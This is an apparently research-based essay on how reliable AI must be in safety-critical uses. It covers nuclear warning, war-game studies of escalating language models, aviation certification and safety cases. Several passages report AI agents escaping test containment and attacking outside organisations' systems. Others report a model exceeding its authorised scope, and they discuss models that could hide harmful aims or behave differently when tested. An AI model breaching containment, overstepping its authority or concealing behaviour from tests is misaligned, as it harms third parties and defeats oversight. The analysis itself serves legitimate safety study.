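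The AI system is the better choice if the yearly chance of a bad update is below 0.8%. By the rule of three, hospitals would need about 375 years without a bad update to show this from experience. They would do better to limit the harm by trying each update in 1% of hospitals first. If they caught the fault there, a bad update would kill about 100 people instead of 10,000. The expected total would fall to 21 deaths a year, and using the system would clearly be better than waiting.

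### Harm that nobody can undo or learn from

Using an imperfect system early makes more sense if people can stop when it goes wrong. For example, a system might be equally likely to save 100 lives a year or to cause 200 deaths a year. If its users learn which after a year and withdraw it if it is harmful, trying it saves 400 lives on average over ten years. If they cannot withdraw it, trying it instead leads to an average of 500 additional deaths over the same period. Waiting for more evidence is then much more valuable, especially if a single failure could destroy a city.

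Users also have to find out which kind of system they have. Road crashes leave police reports, and a missed breast cancer is usually discovered within a few years. Reactor emergencies and missile attacks are too rare to provide similar evidence, so nobody can say how reliable people are at judging them, let alone whether an AI system is better. Kalra and Groves's argument that early use speeds up improvement also fails here, because years without an emergency provide little data for improving the system.

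### Who bears the risk

Total deaths can also fall while deaths in some groups rise. If new cars kill 100 fewer of their own passengers and 40 more pedestrians a year, they save 60 lives on balance, but pedestrians face more risk and get nothing in return. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls the cost of delay perhaps the strongest argument against research on how automated cars should behave. But it also cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's reply that reducing overall deaths may be unethical if one group's safety comes at another's expense.

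An imperfect system is easier to defend when the people it puts at risk also benefit from it. Airbags protect the same people they can injure, and Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do. Weapons and missile-warning systems are harder to defend this way, because their mistakes can kill people in other countries who gain nothing from the systems and had no say in their use.

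## How could a good-enough system cause a catastrophe?

Most failures of an AI system do limited harm, even in a hospital or a power station. But a system that is good enough for ordinary work could contribute to a catastrophe in at least three ways. It could help convince a government, wrongly, that its country is under nuclear attack. It could become so widely used that essential services would stop if it stopped working. Or, if it is an advanced AI that acts on its own, it could do something disastrous that its developers believed it would not or could not do.

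### Why most nuclear alarms are false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any given day, which means about one false alarm in 30 years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in a million per day, and that the system never misses one. (These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack.) Then

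chance that an alarm is real = a / (a + f)

where a is the daily chance of an attack and f is the daily chance of a false alarm. The answer is 1 in 101, so an alarm is right about 1% of the time, even though the system has four nines of reliability if counted per day.

For most alarms to be correct, false alarms would have to happen less than once in a million days (about 2,700 years). By the rule of three, showing this from experience would take about 8,000 years without a false alarm.

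Now suppose the military adds an AI model that examines each alarm and is right 99% of the time, whether the alarm is real or false. Out of 10,100 alarms, 100 would be real and 10,000 false. The model would confirm 99 of the real ones and 100 of the false ones. So when it confirms an attack, the chance that the attack is real is still only about 50%.

Such a model could make the world safer because it would dismiss 99 of every 100 false alarms, though it would also dismiss one of every 100 real attacks. The danger is that an officer who hears that a 99% accurate system has confirmed an attack will be 99% sure the attack is real.

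If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per day, 91% of the original system's alarms would be correct. Leaders would then have good reason to take an alarm more seriously, so a false one would be especially dangerous.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system, and screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at several other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes they concluded that the alarm was false.

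On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the system, which was new. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the false alarms.

In 1979, officers checked the alarm against independent data, and in 1983 Petrov checked a different alarm against what he knew about how a war would start. AI could make some of these comparisons faster, but the 1979 alarm would have been particularly hard for it to judge. There are no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train a warning model mainly on simulated ones. The 1979 data also came from a simulation, so the model might well have classified it as a real attack with high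 confidence. If the same model also interpreted the radar data, the officers would have lost much of their independent check.

AI may also enter the process before anyone launches a missile. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that the American military is building AI into systems that predict nuclear launches and identify what the military could disable to prevent them. A mistaken prediction would be harder to catch than a false report of a missile in flight, because radar can check the report but not the prediction.

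### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what language models do when they are in charge during a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model play eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear attack. The models were not told that it was a simulation. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from three starting points: no conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack.

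None of the models significantly de-escalated over the two weeks from any starting point. Nuclear attacks were rare as a share of all actions. In the simulations that began without a conflict, they made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, 0.20% of Llama 2's and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's. But GPT-3.5's 0.21% still amounted to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear attacks 7% of the time.

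*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, in each of which two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

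In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Eight of the options involved some concession to the opponent, and no model ever chose one. The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached each level:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
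| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Payne built random accidents into the game, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began when an accident replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this design. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made an action milder. The post adds that aggression tended to win the game, and that some of Payne's figures for the models' behaviour include these accidents.

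Payne's most relevant result for missile warning is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it fairly restrained, but leaders who receive a missile warning always face a deadline. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

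Games between models provide some evidence of how a model behaves, which anyone deciding whether to take its advice in a crisis needs to know. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a "category error" to treat these games as war games, whose purpose is to study how people make decisions. They are right that games between models reveal little about what human leaders would do.

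Panda and Reddie also find it unsurprising that the models escalate. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter opponents. If this explanation is correct, other models trained on the same texts probably have a similar bias, and consulting a second model would do little to correct it.

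The bias may be fairly easy to reduce. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear attacks fell from 0.08 per country per simulation to none. But they ran only ten simulations with that prompt, too few to rule out nuclear attacks in as many as a quarter of all simulations.

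Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Rivera and colleagues also think that models are more likely to advise people than to act alone, but they warn that people may come to follow the advice with little thought.

### Promises to keep humans in control

The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that humans would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States on the same principle. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call this a valuable first step in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published by War on the Rocks. They say AI in nuclear operations is not currently a priority for the Pentagon, although work continues on uses such as protecting nuclear command systems from cyberattack.

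There has been little progress since. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. The Russian site also reported that Russia, China and the US were seeking an agreement on human control around a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. In a declaration released there, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no time frame and did not commit to reducing arsenals, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

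The existing promises cover the decision to launch, but not the information a leader bases it on. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, presents the agreement with China as only a starting point, since AI is beginning to enter nuclear command and early warning. A president might have ten minutes to respond to an alarm that a 99% accurate model has confirmed. The president would formally be in control, but unless someone explained that the chance of a real attack may be only 50%, the model's output would largely determine the decision.

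It is also hard to check whether a country keeps such a promise, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not software. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to physically isolate launch systems from networks that run AI. Warning data would reach command centres only through one-way links, with a human operator at each.

Some governments might gain by giving up control over nuclear launches. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer in advance makes the threat more credible. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this on more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes.

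Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports that members of the public were over 13% more likely to believe a nuclear threat if a machine would carry it out. Members of parliament were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position, so the advantage of automating the threat is modest. A government could also get much of that advantage by falsely claiming to have automated its weapons. Bluffing would be safer than automating them, but opponents would have to guess which the government had done.

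### Services that cannot do without AI

Using an AI system can become more dangerous over time even if the system does not get any worse. Suppose an electricity company uses a model to balance supply and demand, and the model fails once every ten years. At first, experienced staff can take over within an hour. Twenty years later those staff have retired, and restoring manual control takes a week. The company may have judged the risk correctly when it bought the model, but the risk is now much larger.

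AI systems also increasingly depend on one another. In a hypothetical example from *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, a chatbot finds a web page whose author used AI to summarise a report on a Covid model, and an AI coding assistant had helped write the model. The post says such chains fail all the time but are useful enough that people keep building on them. It predicts that electricity supply, medicine production and military defence will rely on similar chains.

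Two services may each need the other to recover from a failure. If a power grid needs AI to restart after a blackout, and the data centre that runs the AI needs power from the grid, neither can restart before the other. Engineers can solve this with backup generators if they know about the problem, but they may not know if the dependence runs through a long chain of suppliers.

When many services share a system, one flaw can stop them all at once, just as it can make a backup fail. Ordinary software has already caused such an outage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

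Even that outage was far from a catastrophe. A failure becomes one only if it lasts longer than people can manage without the service, for example until cities run out of clean water. This is more likely if nobody can replace the faulty system quickly. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move its work off Claude, even with other suppliers ready to take over. If every supplier's models shared the fault, there might be nothing to switch to.

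People can tolerate unreliable tools if they keep other ways of doing the job. A commenter under *AI demands unprecedented reliability* mentions search engines, which are very unreliable but still useful. Another suggests learning from the core catcher, a concrete floor beneath some nuclear reactors. If every cooling system fails and the fuel melts through, the floor's shape separates the fuel into amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. It needs no power or operator, so it doesn't depend on anything that has already failed. For a hospital, the equivalent might be a large stock of medicine and staff who regularly practise working without computers. A hospital has to pay for both every year and may need them only once in a generation, so it will often be tempted to cut them.

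### One disaster in a billion actions

The most capable AI systems can act on their own, in many places at once. Their developers rely on alignment and on containment, which limits what a system can reach in case its aims are wrong. Developers cannot guarantee either, so someone has to judge when both are adequate.

A tiny rate of disastrous actions can still be far too high. If one action in a billion is disastrous and copies of a system take a billion actions a day, they will cause one disaster a day on average. To keep the chance of any disaster over ten years below 1%, the rate would have to be lower than about one in 365 trillion actions. Testing cannot come close to showing a rate that low. By the rule of three, a million test actions without a disaster would still be compatible with 3,000 disasters a day.

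For ordinary mistakes, this calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because most actions, such as formatting a spreadsheet, could not cause a disaster however badly they went wrong. If one action in a billion is a serious mistake, but only one action in a million has the potential for disaster, then a billion actions a day would lead to about one disaster every 2,700 years. Limiting what agents have access to may therefore help as much as making them more reliable.

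But the two rates can be multiplied only if mistakes are unrelated to opportunities. A system with harmful aims of its own might behave perfectly in a billion cases where it has nothing to gain and badly in the one case where it could succeed. Its average failure rate would be almost useless for estimating the risk.

### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, several incidents showed that the isolation around AI tests was less reliable than developers had assumed. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three real organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported in September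 that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they show how a developer could underestimate the risk of one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has dangerous aims and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model gets out of its test environment. The developer might multiply the two and put the risk of both happening at 1 in a million. The incidents suggest that the second figure can be far too low. Multiplying is also wrong, because a model with dangerous aims is more likely to try to get out.

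OpenAI later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over a related problem, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision shows that a company will sometimes hold back a model that would be good enough for most of its customers. But a model that exceeded its authority only once in a million tasks would probably have passed the same tests.

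### Can high-reliability engineering work for advanced AI?

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI developers could solve the problem by adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions. He counts himself among those who worry that AI could destroy humanity, but he called that group's wholesale rejection of these practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" such smart people had ever made. In 2022 he added that the most important step was to write a specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages describing how an AI should behave in each use and how much error is acceptable.

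An AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm wrote the LessWrong essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* as a reply to Achiam. Colleagues at the firm built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and what temperatures, vibrations and loads it had to withstand. They understood each device well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its components. Their tests produced detailed measurements as well as a pass or fail, and any mismatch with the predictions could reveal something they had overlooked.

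According to the essay, nobody can specify the behaviour of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in this way. It imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as successful as Amazon. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AI that could do what Bezos did would be valuable because it would think of things its owners had not.

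The essay still treats high-reliability engineering as the bare minimum for AGI. The solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, since engineers could not test it there beforehand. Similarly, AI systems will have to behave well, without a rehearsal, the first time they have an opportunity to take power permanently. The essay leaves open how to apply these engineering practices to AI, but tentatively suggests that a specification would have to cover an AI's motives instead of its individual actions. It largely agrees with Achiam on the standard, but disagrees about whether a long specification would help anyone meet it.

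The essay argues that it isn't enough for a specification to list what an AI must not do, as laws do for people. A capable AI that obeys the letter of the list will find loopholes, while one that reliably obeys its spirit needs only the rule "Don't do bad things." The claim that this one rule would be enough goes too far, because even well-meaning people disagree about what is bad, and detailed rules help them act consistently. But the essay is right that a longer list doesn't make it any easier to build an AI that follows it.

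Others would apply high-reliability engineering to smaller problems. A commenter suggests making language models 99.99% reliable at particular narrow tasks. The essay's author compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. The comparison is fair for an AI that runs companies but less so for a reactor shutdown model, because its job stays the same and engineers know much more about the conditions it will work in.

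Another commenter, who has built highly reliable computer systems, proposes redundancy. If 99.9% of the copies of an AI are aligned, they could police the rest, much as institutions can be more reliable than the people in them. This works only if the copies fail independently. More than half of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a majority vote among them might have approved it.

Even if researchers learn how to apply these practices to AGI, companies may not use them. According to the essay, AI companies lack the ability, culture, time and generally even the desire for such rigorous work. A commenter with long experience of large cloud systems says that beyond about three nines (99.9% reliability), each improvement requires far greater sacrifices than the last. Besides spending more money, a company has to develop more slowly and offer fewer features, which it will be reluctant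 to do in a race.

### Is gradual deployment enough?

Many people who build AI expect to make it safe by trial and error, as engineers have done with most technologies. If AI improves in small steps, each system will reveal its faults while they can do only limited harm, and developers can correct them in the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes learning from each deployed system as central to the company's approach. One commenter under the LessWrong essay finds current language models relatively easy to align with written specifications but expects later designs to be much harder.

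The incidents of 2026 support this view up to a point. They came to light within months, the harm was limited, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their riskier work in response. But the companies did not discover that their tests were improperly isolated until agents had reached other people's systems. The first corrections were also not enough. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after another agent got past its restrictions.

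The essay objects that small steps don't help if the last one differs too much from those before it. Millions of AI systems that think faster than people and can invent new technology would be in a very different position from any system in a test. The essay compares this to the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe. Physicists on the Manhattan Project relied instead on calculations showing that the reaction would not sustain itself, but nobody knows how to do a comparable calculation for AI.

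The analogy assumes that the smaller tests give no warning, which has not been true of AI so far. Gradual correction could be enough if milder failures continue to precede serious ones, and if people can still shut the systems down when they see the milder ones. But more capable systems may also be better at recognising tests and hiding what they do. A year with fewer incidents than 2026 could then mean either that the corrections are working or that developers have stopped noticing the failures.

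## How do safety-critical fields keep inadequate systems out, and can AI be held to the same rules?

Before an aircraft carries passengers, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that every system on board is reliable enough for its job. The more harm a failure could do, the more evidence the regulator requires. AI developers could in principle make the same kind of case, but much of aviation's evidence comes from knowing exactly how a system works, and nobody knows exactly how a language model works.

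### How regulators approve an aircraft system

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer wants to add a computer that moves a control surface on the tail. Its engineers first list the ways the computer could fail, such as freezing or moving the surface at the wrong moment, and classify each failure by the harm it could do. The class determines the maximum failure rate allowed, which is one per billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure.

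The class also determines how carefully they must develop the software. Most manufacturers follow DO-178C, an international standard with five levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the code |
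| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

For example, a program might open a valve if the pressure and the temperature are both high. Level C needs only one test, with both high, to run the command that opens the valve. Level B also needs a test in which the valve stays shut. Level A needs three tests (both high, only the pressure high, only the temperature high), which together show that changing either reading alone can change whether the valve opens.

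At the stricter levels, developers must also trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. This exposes code that serves no requirement and might do something unexpected in flight.

Under DO-178C, regulators accept a rigorous process in place of a measured failure rate for software. A developer who meets all 71 objectives has not measured a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because no feasible trial could. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testing at this level must be backed by a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them.

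If the regulator is satisfied with the evidence, it certifies the design. After an accident or a serious incident, investigators look for the cause to prevent another. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this, and it is independent of the FAA and can criticise it. The FAA can then order airlines to repair or ground every aircraft of the type.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

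This process failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, and it did what its engineers had specified. Bloomfield and Rushby list it among system failures, in which parts that meet their requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated, sometimes after one component breaks.

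The trouble began when Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. The permitted probability of a major failure is 10,000 times higher than that of a catastrophic one. The rating also let Boeing rely on a single sensor, which the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures would otherwise have forbidden. According to the House transportation committee's final report in 2020, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

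During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and many FAA staff working on the approval did not know about the change.

Boeing had commercial reasons not to draw attention to MCAS. It was trying to catch up with a more efficient Airbus, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly it. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing employees, to whom the FAA delegates some of its work, also did much of the checking. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

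Congress then changed the law. One new duty, described in the FAA's *N 8110.120*, is to check at several points during certification whether changes to a system have made it novel or unusual. This check might have caught the growth of MCAS. Certification still has value, since no crash of an American airliner killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. But a strict limit on failure rates doesn't protect people if the manufacturer can assign a failure to a less severe class and then check its own work.

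### Why learned systems fit badly

A conventional program starts with a list of what it must do. Nobody can write such a list for a system that recognises runways, because no set of rules describes how every runway looks in every light. Engineers instead train the system on labelled pictures, which leaves part of the specification implicit in the data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* how this undermines the evidence that DO-178C requires.

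Tracing is the rule that neural networks most obviously fail to meet. A trained network consists of numbers called weights, and engineers cannot point to the weights that carry out a particular requirement. A joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aviation standards, notes that people cannot directly understand such a design. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of a system.

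The tests in the table also become meaningless for neural networks. Every input passes through all the neurons to some degree, so a single input can exercise 100% of them. A runway detector could therefore pass after being tested on one photograph taken on a sunny day.

Bezzecchi and colleagues reject the idea that these systems are simply random. A trained model that nobody changes will respond consistently to similar inputs. It is difficult to show that the model will also respond well to inputs unlike those in its training data, and engineers cannot do this by reading its logic.

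Frequent updates undermine this evidence as they do trials, so Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever a change affects. A system that keeps learning while in use would have to be retested continually. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that such a system may get worse as it adapts and may need recurrent certification.

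### What the FAA and EASA propose

The FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), are both starting with systems that can do little harm. The FAA works from individual applications. One of the earliest came from Collins Aerospace, whose small neural network suggests an efficient cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, so the system needed only Level D. Collins submitted test results and a description of the network, its training data and the conditions it would work in. The FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough for this system, but did not relax the standard for AI.

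The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prefers to write the rules first. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will initially accept machine learning only in systems below the two strictest assurance levels, A and B, and only if the developer has trained the model on labelled examples before installing it. Developers must also estimate how much worse the model could perform on new data than on its test data. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA confirms that it is limiting how critical an AI system can be and barring safety-related systems from learning while in service.

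In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In June 2026, it published draft guidance on advanced automation, where the responsible person may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). Such systems are probably a long way from approval. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects it will be 2050 before it approves AI whose decisions nobody can override.

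The amount of evidence a system needs will depend on how much people rely on it. In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) explains that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. EASA adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, which fits the evidence on automation bias.

A shared technical standard is late. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected a first version in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft due at the end of December. It will cover only Levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The FAA also worries that the draft focuses on how developers build a model rather than how the finished model behaves. It wants figures for, among other things, the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input.

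Pilots and manufacturers want different things from these rules. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, wants new regulations only where regulators have identified real gaps. Both positions are compatible with what regulators are doing now. For now, aviation holds AI to the same rules mainly by keeping it out of the jobs where the strictest rules apply.

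"Overarching Properties" may be another way to approve learned systems, and Paul, Prince and colleagues apply them to AI in a study sponsored by the FAA. Under this approach, a developer can choose how to build a system, but has to argue convincingly that its intended behaviour is right, that it behaves as intended, and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm.

### Safety cases

In some industries, approval rests entirely on a safety case, an argument that the system is safe, like the ones Waymo uses for new software. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers considered them. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its platform is safe, and the regulator checks whether the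 explanation holds.

Suppose a power company wants to use an AI model with a separate circuit that shuts the reactor down above a fixed temperature. Its main claim is that the two together miss at most one emergency in 10,000. It supports this with three smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model misses at most 1% of emergencies | It missed none of 300 varied simulated ones |
| The circuit misses at most 0.1% | Long experience with circuits of the same design |
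| They fail independently | They have separate sensors and power supplies |

Multiplying the two rates gives one missed emergency in 100,000, ten times better than the claim. But a reviewer asks whether every emergency raises the temperature, and learns that 5% begin with a loss of pressure and do not heat the reactor until it is too late. The circuit misses all of these, so the combined rate is

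0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0005

or one emergency in 2,000. The company adds a pressure switch, which leaves only 0.5% of emergencies that the circuit cannot detect. The rate falls to about one in 17,000, and the claim seems to hold again.

The reviewer then points out that these remaining emergencies are unusual, so the model may do worse on them. If it misses 10% of them, the combined rate is back to one in 2,000, and 300 ordinary simulations would probably not have revealed that miss rate. The company now knows that it has to simulate these unusual emergencies next.

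The main criticism of safety cases, which the engineer Nancy Leveson set out in 2011, is that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a less persistent reviewer may accept the result. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork.

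Supporters of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. A careful reader could have noticed that the Nimrod's safety case left about 40% of the hazards "open". Some engineers now also record reasons why an argument might be wrong, and they must answer each one before relying on the argument. The same bias also affects other kinds of assessment, such as Boeing's assessment of MCAS, which relied on a convenient assumption about pilots. These replies are convincing if the reviewer has the expertise to find the gaps and the power to refuse approval. Without such a reviewer, a safety case could make a bad system look better than it would with no safety case.

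*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends safety cases to the most capable AI models. It holds that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training.

Requiring a safety case before training makes sense because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than after a release. But a case written before training cannot include tests of the finished model. The developer would have to predict the model's abilities from those of earlier models and show that containment would hold even if the prediction were wrong. Engineers can inspect containment in advance, so a determined reviewer might have found some of the weaknesses that OpenAI discovered only through the attack. The requirement would achieve much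 less if the developer judged its own case.

### Do current AI rules state a required reliability?

Aviation rules specify how reliable a system has to be and who checks it. Few AI rules do both:

| Rule | Required reliability | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| FAA rules for large aircraft | A failure rate for each severity | The FAA, partly through manufacturers' staff |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | "Appropriate", with no figure | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body |
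| US national security memorandum | A definition, with no figure | The agencies that buy and use the AI |
| US rules for high-impact federal AI | No figure | The agency that uses the AI |
| FDA plans for updating medical AI | Criteria set for each device | The maker, under a plan the FDA has authorised |
| California's frontier AI law | No figure | The developer |
| New York City's law on hiring tools | No figure | An independent auditor |

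The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and requires providers to state that accuracy in the instructions. A stated figure helps buyers, but it can be far too high, as the developer's figure for the Epic Sepsis Model was. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and lending, providers assess their own compliance. Outside bodies check AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. The Act exempts purely military systems.

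These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that took effect in July moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards were not ready. Those standards could still add the figures that the Act lacks.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells US military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. This resembles the engineering definition but leaves out the probability, so nobody can use it to decide whether one failure in 100 is acceptable. Its definition of robustness is more demanding than many because it includes conditions the system was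 not intended for.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, calls this standard precise in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Michael Horowitz. He welcomes the way the memorandum makes assurance a contract term and brings testing into government. The clearest contract term, however, concerns control. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system or materially change it without their approval, and they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. A supplier could comply fully with these requirements and still deliver a model that is wrong one time in 100.

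The memorandum also calls for standard test methods and a test range, which could eventually produce the missing figures. But the agencies responsible for testing have orders to adopt the newest models "without delay", so they face much the same conflict as Boeing's employees did. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports holding commanders accountable but doubts that everyone will trust this administration to carry out the policy.

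Civilian agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, and stop using it if it does not comply. But the agency decides what counts as good enough, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

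The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in dealing with updates. A company that makes medical AI can submit a plan for future changes along with the product. For software that finds strokes on brain scans, the plan might let the company retrain the model on scans from new hospitals and release it without another review, provided it still finds at least 90% of strokes in a specified test. This gives regulators a figure to enforce without halting every improvement. This approach suits software with one narrow job much better than a chatbot that doctors can ask about anything.

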